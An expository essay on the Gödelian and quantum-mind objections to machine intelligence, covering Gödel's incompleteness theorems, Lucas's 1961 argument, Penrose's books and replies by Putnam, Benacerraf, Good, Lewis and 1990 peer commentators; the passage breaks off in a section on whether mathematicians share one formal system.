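# Gödelian and Quantum-Mind Objections to Machine Intelligence in the 1990s

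## What the objection claims and what it was aimed at

The Gödelian objection to machine intelligence is the argument that no computer, however fast or well programmed, could do everything human mathematicians can. It starts from the incompleteness theorems, two results in mathematical logic that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas used them in 1961 to argue that the mind is not a machine. Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist also at Oxford, revived the argument in two books, *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), and conjectured that undiscovered physics in the brain makes human understanding possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* reports a wide consensus that arguments of this kind fail, though critics disagree about where they go wrong.

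When Penrose wrote, some forecasters expected machines to match and then surpass human intelligence within a few decades. The roboticist Hans Moravec published one such forecast in 1988. Vernor Vinge (1993), a mathematician and science-fiction writer, predicted in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that the technological means to create superhuman intelligence would exist in less than thirty years. He based the date largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware.

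Forecasts based on hardware make sense if thinking is a kind of computation, so that enough computing power and the right program would produce a mind. Penrose attacked this idea. The computer scientist Jon Doyle (1990), in *Roger Penrose’s The Emperor’s New Mind*, took the whole point of Penrose's 1989 book to be a denial that thinking is basically what a very complicated computer does. Dennett (1989), in *Review of The Emperor's New Mind*, wrote that some scientists and philosophers find the idea of a conscious computer beautiful, while others find it deeply repellent.

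Summarising his book in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, Penrose (1990) claimed that conscious thinking is not algorithmic, and that a computer therefore could not properly simulate everything the brain does. If he was right, the hardware trend was irrelevant, because running programs faster does not help with a task that no program can perform.

### Turing machines and formal systems

A claim about what no program can do needs a definition of "program" that covers programs nobody has written yet. Alan Turing supplied one in the mid-1930s with the Turing machine, an imaginary device that moves along an unlimited tape marked with 0s and 1s. It has a finite number of internal states and a fixed, finite list of instructions. At each step it reads one symbol and follows the instruction for that symbol and its current state, which determines what it writes, which way it moves and which state it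 enters next. It continues until it reaches an instruction to halt, and the marks left on the tape are its answer.

Gödel and the American logician Alonzo Church proposed quite different-looking definitions at about the same time, and all of them turned out to cover the same tasks. Most mathematicians therefore accept the Church–Turing thesis, that a Turing machine can carry out any step-by-step mechanical procedure. A task is *computable* if some Turing machine can do it, given as much time and tape as it needs. Real computers have limited time and memory, so they can't do noncomputable tasks either.

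Turing showed that such tasks exist by proving that no program can decide correctly, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually halt. Penrose liked the more visual example of tiling. No algorithm can determine, for every finite set of polygonal tiles, whether copies of them can cover an infinite plane. He also warned that people commonly misread this result, which concerns the whole family of questions at once. For any single set of tiles, the answer is yes or no, so either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" gets it right, and the difficulty is knowing which.

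Logicians study proof in a similarly mechanical form. A formal system, F for short, consists of axioms and rules of inference. A program can check whether a statement is an axiom and whether a step obeys the rules. The statements that follow from the axioms by these rules are the theorems of F, and a program can list them by working through all the possible derivations. Conversely, as Penrose pointed out, for any program that prints mathematical statements, one can build a formal system that has all those statements as axioms. A theorem about formal systems can therefore be relevant to computers.

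The standard example is Peano arithmetic, or PA, a formal system for the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. A handful of its axioms govern zero, the step from each number to the next, addition and multiplication. The rest are instances of induction: if a statement holds of 0, and holds of the next number whenever it holds of a given one, then it holds of every number. In symbols, with x′ for the number after x:

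φ(0) ∧ ∀x[φ(x) → φ(x′)] → ∀x φ(x)

There is one such axiom for each formula φ, hence infinitely many, but a program can recognise them all by their shape.

A system is *consistent* if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Consistency is a minimum requirement, because in ordinary logic an inconsistent system proves every statement in its language. A system is *sound* if everything it proves is true. Every sound system is consistent, because a statement and its negation cannot both be true, but a consistent system can still prove falsehoods, as an example from Gödel's second theorem shows below. Much of the later argument over Penrose depends on which of the two properties a mathematician is supposed to know about.

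### The two theorems

*First incompleteness theorem.* If a consistent formal system F contains a certain modest amount of arithmetic, then there is a statement in the language of F that F neither proves nor disproves.

By the *second incompleteness theorem*, if F is consistent and contains a little more arithmetic than that, then F does not prove Con(F), the arithmetical statement that F is consistent.

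Peano arithmetic (PA) contains enough arithmetic for both of Gödel's incompleteness theorems to apply, and the first holds even for PA without induction. The theorems do not apply to some weak systems. For example, arithmetic with addition but no multiplication is complete, meaning that it proves or disproves every statement in its own language.

Gödel's proof works by turning statements about proofs into statements about numbers. He gave every formula and every derivation a code number. To check whether a derivation really proves a given formula is a mechanical matter, so arithmetic can express the relation "x is the code of a proof in F of the formula with code y". It can then also express "F proves the formula with code y", which means only that some such x exists. From this material Gödel built a statement G(F), now called the Gödel sentence of F, for which F proves the following equivalence:

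G(F) ↔ "F does not prove G(F)"

People often say that G(F) asserts its own unprovability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy advises treating this description with caution, since the equivalence guarantees only that the two sides are both true or both false, which is enough for the argument that follows.

Suppose F proves G(F). Then a proof exists, and because checking a proof is simple arithmetic, F also proves that such a proof exists. By the equivalence, F then proves the negation of G(F) as well, so F is inconsistent. Hence, if F is consistent, F does not prove G(F). Read as arithmetic, G(F) means that no number is the code of a proof of G(F), so in that case G(F) is true.

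(The other half of the first theorem, that F does not prove the negation of G(F) either, takes slightly more than consistency. F must prove no false statement to the effect that a number with some mechanically checkable property exists. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser removed the extra assumption by using a different sentence, which gives the theorem in the form above.)

The second theorem concerns Con(F), the statement that no number codes a proof in F of 0 = 1. The reasoning two paragraphs back, from the consistency of F to the truth of G(F), is elementary and can be carried out in F. So F proves "if Con(F), then G(F)", and if it also proved Con(F), it would prove G(F). A consistent F does not prove G(F), so it does not prove Con(F) either.

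The reverse implication is even shorter. An inconsistent system proves everything, its own Gödel sentence included; so if there is something F does not prove, F is consistent. F can carry out this reasoning too. Putting the two halves together, F proves

G(F) ↔ Con(F)

The Gödel sentence and the statement of consistency are therefore equivalent inside F. This makes G(F) less mysterious, since written in full it is an enormous formula of no independent interest. A program that derives theorems from the axioms of PA will eventually print "if PA is consistent, then G(PA)", but if PA is consistent, it will never print the unconditional G(PA). A person who wants to claim an advantage over this program has to supply the missing premise that PA is consistent.

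Most mathematicians would accept without hesitation that PA is consistent, because they take its axioms to be plainly true of the whole numbers, and true axioms cannot lead to a contradiction. There are also proofs, including one Gerhard Gentzen gave in 1936, which uses a form of induction that extends beyond the finite numbers through certain infinite orderings and that PA cannot justify. The second theorem allows such proofs because it concerns only what F proves about itself. G(F) is likewise unprovable only relative to particular systems, and if it is added to F as a new axiom, it has a one-line proof. But the enlarged system has a Gödel sentence of its own, and so does every further consistent enlargement whose axioms a program can recognise.

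The second theorem also yields the promised example of a consistent system that is not sound. The system is PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent". If PA is consistent, so is the new system, because a contradiction in it would amount to a proof in PA of PA's own consistency, which the theorem rules out. The added axiom is then false, so the system is not sound.

### Three conclusions that people draw together

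A *Gödelian argument* adds a premise about people to this mathematics and concludes that *mechanism* is false. Mechanism is the thesis that a Turing machine could do everything the human mind can do. Lucas's premise was that people can see the truth of the Gödel sentence of any consistent machine put forward as a model of the mind. Penrose attributed this ability to understanding meaning. He argued that someone who understands what the symbols of F stand for can see that its Gödel sentence is true, even though it cannot be derived by the rules of F, and so insight must be something other than rule-following. This argument has real force, since mathematicians trust the axioms of PA because they understand them and did not derive that trust from PA.

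If the argument works, it shows that some human behaviour is noncomputable. An outside observer could in principle notice the difference, because people could establish correct mathematical statements that a given program would never print. The claim has to be about idealised people, since any actual mathematician produces a finite number of theorems before dying, and a program could simply store the list. *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, credits this objection to Boyer (1983). Lucas replied that the question is about what a living person could still go on to do. That is a fair reply, but it places the noncomputable ability in an unlimited range of possible performances, which no finite test could cover.

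The claim that computers cannot be conscious is a different one, and it is compatible with mechanism about behaviour. The philosopher John Searle held both views. In his Chinese room thought experiment, he follows a program's rules by hand and gives correct written answers to questions in Chinese, a language he does not understand. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding, but he accepted that a computer could in principle simulate all of a brain's activity. Penrose found the Chinese room quite persuasive against the simple programs of its day but inconclusive against vastly more complicated ones. He took a stronger position than Searle, holding that computers could not properly simulate even the outward signs of consciousness.

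The claim that matters for a forecast is that machines cannot surpass people in practice. Strictly speaking, Vinge and Moravec needed only this claim to be false. Their predictions could come true even if machines have no inner life, or if people keep some noncomputable ability that machines can do without in science, engineering and the design of better machines. Two of the routes Vinge listed, close links between people and computers and the biological improvement of the human intellect, even leave a human brain in place to supply whatever is noncomputable. By his own account, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Lucas had a way of showing for each proposed machine that the mind beats it in one respect and is therefore different from it. He did not claim that minds are better than machines across the board.

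Penrose did connect noncomputability to what machines can do in practice. He argued that a properly intelligent machine would have to be conscious, and he guessed that no computer of the present kind would properly pass the Turing test (in which a questioner tries to tell a machine from a person by typed conversation), at least not in the foreseeable future. On this view, the Gödel sentence is only where the failure of computation can be proved, and people use the faculty it reveals whenever they understand anything. If so, a machine without that faculty would fall short in much more than logic. But this argument depends on a general view of intelligence that Gödel's theorems do not supply, and it does not obviously cover the chess computer Deep Thought, which Penrose himself mentioned. Deep Thought had already beaten grandmasters in some games, relying much more on calculation and much less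 on intuitive judgement than human players do.

Penrose turned to quantum physics because he took the mind to be physical. If the mind does something noncomputable, he reasoned, then some physical process in the brain must be noncomputable too. He thought this process most likely occurred at the poorly understood border between quantum and classical physics. His later work with the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff, on a theory called Orch OR, placed it in structures inside nerve cells.

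This sort of physicalism also limits what the objection can rule out. If a brain uses a noncomputable process, engineers might learn to use it too. *Excerpts from The Spike* reports that Vinge made this reply, saying that the research might take some extra decades but the singularity would still follow. Penrose had allowed for such a device in 1990, although he preferred not to call it a machine and thought that nobody yet understood enough physics to build one, even in principle.

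## From Turing to Lucas and Good, 1947 to 1979

Turing answered the Gödelian argument before Lucas made it. In February 1947 he lectured to the London Mathematical Society on the computer he was designing, and accepted that no machine can answer every mathematical question correctly. He took this to mean only that a machine which never makes mistakes cannot also be intelligent. The theorems leave open how much intelligence a machine could show if nobody expected it to be infallible. Human mathematicians make mistakes when they try new techniques, and their colleagues let them try again, so Turing asked for the same fair play for machines.

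The halting problem, the question of which programs eventually halt on which inputs, shows how much difference this makes. No program can solve it outright, but it is easy to write one that starts by announcing, for each program and input, that the program never halts. It then runs them all side by side, a few steps at a time, and withdraws an announcement whenever that program halts. Each verdict is eventually right and then never changes, although an onlooker can't tell which of the verdicts still standing are final. No program could print the final collection of verdicts without ever retracting one.

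Turing returned to the subject in 1950, in "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", under the heading "the mathematical objection". He pointed out that nobody had proved the human intellect free of the same limitation. People feel superior when they catch a machine in an error, he argued, but they often give wrong answers themselves. Each such "petty triumph" is also over only one machine, and another machine might have answered correctly.

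According to *Alan Turing and the Mathematical Objection* (2003), Turing held that mathematicians can invent new rules and methods of proof without limit, so their output is not a computable sequence. Lucas later argued something similar, but Turing expected machines to do the same by learning. In the 1947 lecture he imagined a machine that would alter its own instructions in response to experience, and he wanted it to have contact with people. This contact matters because a machine that modifies itself in isolation, by a fixed rule, is still a single Turing machine with a single formal system. If a machine keeps learning from people, its program does not determine what they will teach it.

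### Gödel's disjunction

Gödel drew a more cautious conclusion than Lucas would. He gave it in the Gibbs Lecture to the American Mathematical Society, at Brown University in December 1951. As Barcsák (2025), in *The Ethics of Logic*, quotes it, either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine", or there are absolutely unsolvable Diophantine problems. (Diophantine problems are questions about whole-number solutions of equations, and Gödel knew how to turn statements such as Con(F) into questions of this kind.)

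The two alternatives depend on whether some formal system F proves exactly what idealised mathematicians could ever prove by any method, with all of it true. If such an F exists, it is consistent, so Con(F) is true and F cannot prove it. F cannot disprove it either, since F proves no falsehoods. Mathematicians can prove only what F proves, so they will never settle Con(F). If no such F exists, the mind surpasses every machine.

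To prove the first half of the disjunction, Gödel would have had to rule out the second. That means showing that human beings could in principle settle every such problem, and the incompleteness theorems give no help with this. What he privately believed is less certain. Lucas (1996), in *The Gödelian Argument*, took it to be clear that Gödel thought the second half false, while the logician Roman Kossak writes that Gödel believed both halves and saw no way to prove either. (Logicians have since given the disjunction itself a formal treatment.)

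Gödel also allowed in the lecture that some finite rule might produce all the axioms people find evident. In that case, he said, people could never know with mathematical certainty that everything the rule produces is true. The lecture did not appear in print until 1995, and in the meantime others had to work this out for themselves.

### Lucas's challenge

Lucas read "Minds, Machines and Gödel" to the Oxford Philosophical Society on 30 October 1959, and the journal *Philosophy* printed it in 1961. He wrote it in response to Turing's 1950 paper. He could have used Turing's theorem about machines, which is easier to prove, but he preferred Gödel's because it involves the concept of truth.

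*Minds, Machines and Goedel* (Lucas, 1961) argues that a machine cannot be an adequate model of the mind. A machine has a finite number of parts, and so a definite number of types of operation and of built-in assumptions. It may contain a randomising device, such as one that counts how many radium atoms have decayed in the past half-minute, provided the device only chooses between steps the rules already allow. An observer can write the assumptions down as axioms and the operations as rules of inference. Whatever the machine does then corresponds to a proof in a formal system, and the statements it can "produce as true" are the system's theorems. If the system is consistent and contains simple arithmetic, it has a Gödel sentence that the machine can't produce, but that any rational being can see is true by following Gödel's reasoning.

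(In the course of his exposition Lucas wrote that a consistent system can prove only truths, which confuses consistency with soundness. The mistake does no damage at this point, since the Gödel sentence of a consistent system is true whether or not the system is sound.)

Lucas compared the dispute to a game in which the mechanist has the first turn. The mechanist must specify a definite machine and claim that it is equivalent to Lucas, and Lucas then looks for something it can't do. If the mechanist offers an improved machine, Lucas gets another turn. This was his answer to Turing's remark about petty triumphs. He agreed that the sentence the machine can't prove is trivial and that no one triumphs over all machines at once. But the mechanist needs one machine that matches the mind, and Lucas claimed he could fault any single machine anyone named. That claim is consistent with being unable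 to triumph over all machines at once, just as every number has a greater one although no number is greater than all the others.

An obvious reply to Lucas is to build a machine that adds its own Gödel sentence to its axioms, then the Gödel sentence of the enlarged system, and so on without end. Lucas called the added component a Gödelizing operator. He answered that a machine with this operator is a different machine, with its own Gödel sentence that is not in the infinite series.

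The logician Hartley Rogers had suggested a machine that adopts unproved statements provisionally and drops them if they lead to a contradiction, which is closer to Turing's fallible machine. Lucas objected that such a machine might adopt the negation of its Gödel sentence and be stuck with a falsehood that never produces a contradiction. More generally, he argued that a machine works either at random or by definite rules, and that Gödel's method applies to any machine that works by rules. But the halting example above also works by definite rules, and the set of verdicts it finally settles on is not the set of theorems of any formal system, so Gödel's theorem does not apply to those verdicts in the way Lucas needed.

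Turing had speculated that machines, like a nuclear pile, might behave quite differently above a critical size. Lucas accepted that a sufficiently complicated construction might begin to have a mind of its own, but said it would then no longer be a machine "within the meaning of the act", because anything that can answer its own Gödel question is not a Turing machine. He never denied that people might one day manufacture a mind. He was arguing against explanations in which a system's rules and initial state fix the limits of what it can do, and he cared because he thought such explanations threatened free will and moral responsibility.

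### Putnam and the question of consistency

Lucas tried out the argument on the philosopher Hilary Putnam in a bar in Princeton. Putnam replied that to know the Gödel sentence is true, one must first know that the system is consistent. He published the objection in 1960, and Rucker (2020) still regards it as the best counterargument.

Let T be the system the mechanist proposes. Since T proves "if T is consistent, then G(T)", Lucas can establish something T cannot prove only if he knows that T is consistent. He has good grounds for claiming to know this about Peano arithmetic, which is why the argument is convincing for simple systems. But a system that matched everything a mathematician can do might be enormously complicated, and there is no general method for determining whether such systems are consistent. Putnam identified the mistake as inferring "if T is consistent, I can see that G(T)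 is true" from "I can see that if T is consistent, G(T) is true". The inference fails because T may be consistent without Lucas knowing it.

Lucas (1968), in *Satan stultified*, replied that he gets the missing premise from the mechanist. Anyone who says that T is equivalent to Lucas must also accept that T is consistent, since an inconsistent system would assert everything and be useless as a model of a mind. If the mechanist hesitates, Lucas asks whether T can prove its own Gödel sentence, G(T). If the answer is yes, T is inconsistent and therefore ruled out. If the answer is no, there is something T does not prove, so T is consistent and G(T) is true.

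When Lucas asks whether T proves G(T), he is in effect asking whether T is consistent. The mechanist may not know, or may guess wrong, and Lucas can learn no more from the answer than the mechanist knew. If an honest and well-informed mechanist gave the machine the same answer, the machine could derive G(T) from it as easily as Lucas does.

Lucas also defended the claim that human beings are consistent. He said that people contradict themselves by mistake, not as a settled policy, and withdraw something when they find a contradiction, whereas an inconsistent machine would produce both contradictory statements and any other statement as well. When early set theory turned out to be inconsistent, mathematicians replaced it. Lucas conceded that he had no formal proof of his own consistency and called his belief in it an act of faith that any reasoning being has to make.

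This is a persuasive account of how reasonable people behave, and it refutes the crude suggestion that people are machines which say anything at all. But it doesn't give Lucas the premise he needs. People who repair contradictions when they find them may still hold one they haven't found, perhaps because its shortest derivation is longer than any proof that anyone will write. A machine could also follow the same policy. And having to assume that one is consistent doesn't seem to amount to knowing it.

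### Benacerraf's machine that cannot know itself

Putnam's Princeton colleague Paul Benacerraf examined what would follow from granting Lucas most of what he asked for. In *God, the Devil, and Gödel*, Benacerraf (1967) first complained that Lucas was unclear about what he could prove that the machine could not. Lucas can't derive the Gödel sentence from the machine's axioms by the machine's rules either. He argues for it informally, and Benacerraf asked why the machine couldn't do the same. Lucas had a good answer to this objection. Everything a machine does follows from its program, so one can treat its whole output, including any informal arguments, as the theorems of one larger formal system.

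Benacerraf then rebuilt the argument for the whole output. Take everything I can prove, in a sense of "prove" that allows me to prove only truths, and suppose that for some machine W, whose program I have in front of me, the following all hold:

- I can prove that W contains basic arithmetic.
- I can prove that everything W proves follows from things I can prove.
- W proves everything that I can prove, and whatever follows from it.

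I prove only truths, so my output is consistent, and this argument proves that it is. I can also prove that W's theorems all follow from mine, so I can prove that W is consistent. Because I know W's program and know that W contains arithmetic, I can express its consistency as the arithmetical statement Con(W). But W proves everything I can prove, so W proves Con(W), and by Gödel's second theorem W is inconsistent. Since W's theorems follow from mine, my output also leads to a contradiction, which is impossible if everything in it is true.

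The three assumptions therefore can't all be correct. Lucas would reject the third, the mechanist's assumption. Benacerraf pointed out that one could reject another instead. I may be a Turing machine whose program is so complicated that I can't establish that I can prove everything it proves. Watching the machine's output would not help, because Gödel's construction requires the program itself. Benacerraf concluded that if I am a Turing machine, my own nature prevents me from obeying the injunction "know thyself". Gödel had said essentially the same thing in the unpublished lecture.

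Lucas considered Benacerraf's position empty, since a mechanist who says only that I am some machine or other has told me nothing. He also thought it incoherent, because Benacerraf says that I am one of the machines even though, for each particular machine, there is an argument showing that I am not that one. But Benacerraf denies that the argument works for every machine. If I am a machine, it fails for the one I am, because I could not establish that machine's consistency. The charge of emptiness would be stronger if my program were unknowable in every way, but Benacerraf's result rules out only a proof of which program it is. A neuroscientist could still identify it on ordinary evidence, which falls short of mathematical certainty.

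In 1996 Lucas added that other mathematicians and computers could help him work out the Gödel sentence of a very complicated machine, as Michael Dummett had pointed out when Lucas first read the paper in Oxford. Their help addresses the calculation, but not the separate question of how he could know that the machine is consistent.

Benacerraf was uneasy about his own reconstruction. In an appendix he showed that the principle "whatever I can prove is true" leads to trouble by itself if it can be used freely in proofs. Take a sentence that amounts to "I cannot prove this sentence". If I could prove it, it would be true, and so I could not prove it. Hence I cannot prove it. But that is the sentence itself, so I have apparently just proved it. An unrestricted informal notion of proof is therefore inconsistent, whether or not machines are involved. C. H. Whiteley had made a simpler point in 1962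 with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula", which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy records. If Lucas asserts it, he is inconsistent, and if he can't assert it, it is a truth that other people can assert but he cannot.

### Good and the naming of ordinals

The statistician I. J. Good, who worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, is now better known for the idea of an intelligence explosion. He opens his paper on that subject, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), by declaring that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. In the same years he argued against Lucas in print, first in a 1965 *New Scientist* article that contained an error about the memory a computer needs, and again in 1967.

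What Good had in mind is easiest to see with Peano arithmetic. Write PA₀ for PA itself, and let each later system add the consistency of the one before:

PA₁ = PA₀ + Con(PA₀)

PA₂ = PA₁ + Con(PA₁)

and so on. If the axioms of PA are true, then so is Con(PA), so all the axioms of PA₁ are true, and the same reasoning applies at every later step. (Truth is needed here, since consistency alone would not be enough. The consistent but unsound system PA plus "PA is inconsistent" becomes inconsistent as soon as one adds the statement of its own consistency.)

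Lucas can therefore beat PA by asserting Con(PA), beat PA₁ by asserting Con(PA₁), and continue in this way. But a program can print all of these statements too, since a single recipe generates them. Put together all the axioms of PA₀, PA₁, PA₂ and so on. The result is a new system, and since it comes after all the finite stages, it gets as its label the first number after all the finite ones, which mathematicians write as ω. PA_ω is an ordinary formal system whose axioms a program can recognise. So it does not prove Con(PA_ω), and Lucas can add that:

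PA_{ω+1} = PA_ω + Con(PA_ω)

After ω+1 come ω+2, ω+3 and eventually ω·2, then ω·3, ω², ω^ω and so on. These labels are transfinite ordinals. One adds a consistency statement at each single step and combines all the earlier systems at each limit, such as ω·2. Applying Lucas's Gödelizing operator repeatedly, and continuing past each limit, produces this sequence. Turing had already described the construction in his dissertation, *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1938).

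The difficulty arises at limit ordinals, where writing down the system's axioms requires a name for the ordinal, meaning a finite description from which a program can recover all the smaller ones. Any particular naming scheme eventually reaches an ordinal it cannot name. Sums, products and powers built from ω never reach the limit of ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on, so that ordinal needs a new symbol, usually ε₀, and the extended scheme eventually runs out too. No program can list correct names for all the ordinals that have them. This limits machines, but people also have to find a new scheme whenever the old one runs out, and nobody has shown that they can always do it.

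Turing proved that any true statement of the form "every number passes this mechanical check" becomes provable just one step after ω, given a suitable description of ω. This does not overcome incompleteness for such statements, because to know that the description is of ω, one must already know that the statement is true.

In *Human and Machine Logic*, Good (1967) concluded that anyone arguing that the mind is superior to machines must base the case on transfinite counting, not on Gödel's theorem. He believed that a sufficiently well-written program could count as far as any person ever will. He rejected the reply that someone can always improve the program, because a program can carry out any improvement the defender of the mind describes, and the defender has no case without describing how to make it.

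Lucas (1968), in a rejoinder with the same title, said that Good had misunderstood the contest. The question was whether one specified machine is equal to one particular person, so it was irrelevant that a second machine could do better. If the aim were to go further than the opponent, the result would be a draw, because each side can always overtake the other. Lucas claimed that the mind was "incontrovertibly unequal" to the machine, not "effortlessly superior" to it. Good answered the next year in "Gödel's Theorem is a Red Herring".

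Lucas was right that Good's second machine does not rescue the first. But to go beyond a machine that has counted a long way into the ordinals, he has to recognise that the machine's names for them are valid and that its system is still consistent, which is the problem Putnam raised. In 1996 Lucas conceded that there is no algorithm for naming the ordinals, but said that people don't need one because they invent new names by ingenuity. He may be right, and mathematicians have kept finding new names. But if he means that human ingenuity will eventually get past the stopping point of every possible program, he is assuming that mechanism is false, which is what he set out to prove. Good undermined Lucas's proof, but had no proof of his own that a program could keep up with people.

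### Lewis on what Lucas can produce

The philosopher David Lewis thought these critics had missed something true in the argument. In *Lucas against Mechanism*, Lewis (1969) credited Lucas with a sound rule of inference, which takes as premises all the statements that some machine can produce and concludes that they are consistent. Lewis used the name Lucas arithmetic for the axioms of PA together with everything that follows from them by ordinary logic and this rule. Anyone who believes the axioms has as much reason to believe Lucas arithmetic, because the rule never leads from truth to falsehood. No machine can have Lucas arithmetic as its output. If one did, its output would include the statement of its own consistency, and so would be inconsistent by Gödel's second theorem.

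If Lucas could produce all of Lucas arithmetic, he would not be a machine, but Lewis saw no reason to think that he could. The rule may take infinitely many premises at once, so some of the proofs are infinitely long and nobody can search for them or check them in the ordinary way. Even in a finite proof, checking that someone has used the rule correctly requires verifying that a given set of statements is exactly the output of a given machine, and a general method for that would also solve the halting problem. Lucas can get beyond PA, as anyone who trusts it can, but he could do so and still be a machine that fails to recognise some theorem of Lucas arithmetic.

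Lucas replied that he did not have to produce the whole of Lucas arithmetic, only to answer whichever machine the mechanist said he was. In his second paper, *Lucas Against Mechanism II* (1979), Lewis accepted these terms. He argued that if the mechanist's accusation is essential, then what Lucas says depends on whether someone has accused him, but a machine's output may depend on its input too.

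Suppose the mechanist correctly says to Lucas, "You are M". Before the accusation, Lucas and M produce the same arithmetical statements, all of which Lewis granted are true. After it, Lucas adds a Gödel sentence expressing the consistency of M's output. Since Lucas is M, M adds the same sentence. Lewis asked which output the sentence is about.

If the sentence is about what M produced before the accusation, it is true, and M can produce it without contradiction, just as PA₁ can prove the consistency of PA. If it is about what M produces after the accusation, which includes the sentence itself, M can't produce it and remain consistent, but Lucas no longer has a good reason to think it true. He trusted the old output, but to trust the new output he would have to assume that the added sentence is true, which is what he was trying to show. The accusation doesn't lead to a contradiction on either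 reading. Lewis noted that there are machines that respond to such accusations in each of these ways, and that for all anyone knows Lucas is one of them.

Lucas continued to hold that if someone accuses him of being a machine M, he can see on that supposition that M's Gödel sentence is true, because M is supposed to be an adequate description of him. On Lewis's first reading, Lucas is right, but M can reach the same conclusion.

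## The Emperor's New Mind and its reviewers, 1989 to 1993

Penrose agreed that Lucas's argument was incomplete. In his summary of *The Emperor's New Mind*, he considered a single mathematician who judges truth by an algorithm, and so in effect by some formal system F. If F is sound, its Gödel sentence is true and the mathematician can't establish it. Penrose wrote that this is not yet a contradiction, because the mathematician has no way to know what F is, let alone to be convinced that it is valid. Putnam and Benacerraf had found the same gap. Penrose tried to close it by replacing the single mathematician with the whole mathematical community.

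### The argument of 1989

Mathematicians can explain their proofs to one another. An argument that convinces one of them will, if it contains no mistake, convince any other who fully grasps it, and Gödel's reasoning is no exception. Penrose inferred that if mathematicians judge truth by algorithms, these algorithms must all be equivalent, so one can speak of a single formal system F that everybody shares. He then argued as follows:

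- If mathematicians could know that F was the system they use, they could construct its Gödel sentence and see that it is true. F does not prove that sentence, so F would not cover everything they can establish.
- Therefore, if they do use some F, it must be so complicated or obscure that they can never know it to be valid.
- But mathematicians do not defer to rules they can't hope to understand. In principle they can reduce every step of a proof to something simple and obvious.

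Penrose concluded that there is no such F. He did not offer this as a strict proof, but he thought it as blatant a reduction to absurdity as anyone could hope for without one. (The claim that no algorithm known to be sound can capture what mathematicians can establish is often called Penrose's first argument, because he added a second in 1994.)

Penrose described recognising a mathematical truth as a kind of seeing, which he called the essence of consciousness. He was a Platonist, who believed that mathematical objects exist independently of the people who study them. He cited the complex numbers as evidence. These include a square root of −1, and mathematicians introduced them as a trick for solving cubic equations but later found them very useful elsewhere, including in quantum theory. Penrose suggested that consciousness involves contact with this mathematical world, and that mathematicians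 can communicate properly only because each of them makes that contact. The psychologist Alan Garnham objected that they would still have to interpret what they found there in the same way, which is no easier to explain than their agreement in practice. But the Gödelian argument does not need Platonism, as long as mathematicians can tell that their methods are sound.

Penrose saw two serious difficulties with the possible objection that natural selection built the shared algorithm into human brains, so that it works although nobody understands it. First, a small random change to a Turing machine's instructions almost always makes it useless, which leaves selection with nothing to improve. Second, selection can act on an algorithm only through its output, which he thought a hopelessly inefficient way of arriving at a valid one. He proposed that consciousness evolved because it lets animals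 make judgements that no algorithm could make.

Thomas Breuel, of the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory at MIT, replied that only some ways of building a Turing machine are so fragile. Computer scientists knew how to design fault-tolerant computations, and in many artificial neural networks a small change to the connection strengths changes the behaviour only slightly. This resolves the first difficulty, but it does not explain how selection for survival produced brains that are good at number theory. It is also unclear how a noncomputable faculty would have made it easier for such brains to evolve.

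Penrose's argument required a noncomputable physical process, and he looked for one by elimination. He judged that Newton's mechanics and Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism were probably computable for his purposes. Chaotic systems are unpredictable in practice, but this only adds something like randomness, which he did not think a brain could use to get past the limits of algorithms. Quantum computers, which the physicist David Deutsch had described in 1985, perform no noncomputable operations either. That left the unsolved problem of how quantum possibilities turn into definite events, and Penrose conjectured that the theory that solved it would be noncomputable.

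### Can mathematicians see that their methods are consistent?

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* printed the summary of *The Emperor's New Mind* in December 1990 with open peer commentary, in which specialists from several fields respond to an article and its author replies. Robin Hanson, in *Has Penrose Disproved A.I.?*, counted 37 reviews in the issue and wrote that most reviewers of the book praised it before disputing one or more of its main theses. The titles in the journal's front matter include "The emperor's old hat" and "And then a miracle happens".

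The main objections concerned four claims: that mathematicians can see that their own methods are consistent, that they all share one fixed system, that if there is no algorithm for insight then mathematicians are not running an algorithm, and that uncomputable physics would make thought uncomputable.

The logician Martin Davis pointed out that finding the Gödel sentence takes no insight. An algorithm can take any consistent set of axioms and produce a polynomial equation that has no whole-number solutions, although the axioms cannot prove this. If insight is needed anywhere, it is to supply the premise Putnam had asked for, that the axioms are consistent. But the great logicians Gottlob Frege, Haskell Curry, Alonzo Church, W. V. Quine and J. Barkley Rosser (who had sharpened Gödel's first theorem) had each proposed a serious system of logic that later turned out to be inconsistent.

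Davis accepted that mathematicians can prove Peano arithmetic consistent by unproblematic methods. He thought most mathematicians would also trust the corresponding equation for ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which are adequate for all ordinary mathematics. Their confidence had grown slowly over almost a century, much as confidence in a physical theory does, and experts were far more cautious about stronger axioms proposed by some set theorists. Davis explained the agreement that impressed Penrose by pointing out that checking a proof in ordinary logic is mechanical, so people who accept the same axioms will agree about what follows from them.

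George Boolos, another logician, told a true story about two distinguished set theorists whom he called J and M. J sent M what he took to be a proof that a theory M liked was inconsistent. The theory was standard set theory plus an axiom stating that a certain very large set exists. M found the mistake on about page 39. Before that, he may have been fairly confident that there was a mistake, but he did not know it. Boolos thought that everyone is in the same position with regard to ordinary set theory, since someone might discover a million-page derivation of 0 = 1 in two hundred years. This applied Putnam's objection to almost all of mathematics.

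Penrose could reply, as Lucas had, that mathematicians replaced the failed systems, and add that a faculty may be real even if it sometimes fails. That reply defends insight into simple systems like Peano arithmetic, which neither Davis nor Boolos disputed. But the F in Penrose's argument has to include everything mathematicians can establish, and experts' confidence has been least reliable for systems that broad.

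### Is there one shared system?

The philosopher Jeremy Butterfield disputed the claim that mathematicians could not be following rules too obscure to understand. He granted that they insist on simple and obvious steps, but argued that a program too complicated for anyone to survey might produce proofs made of such steps. People can check a proof line by line without knowing what process in their brains makes each line seem obvious.

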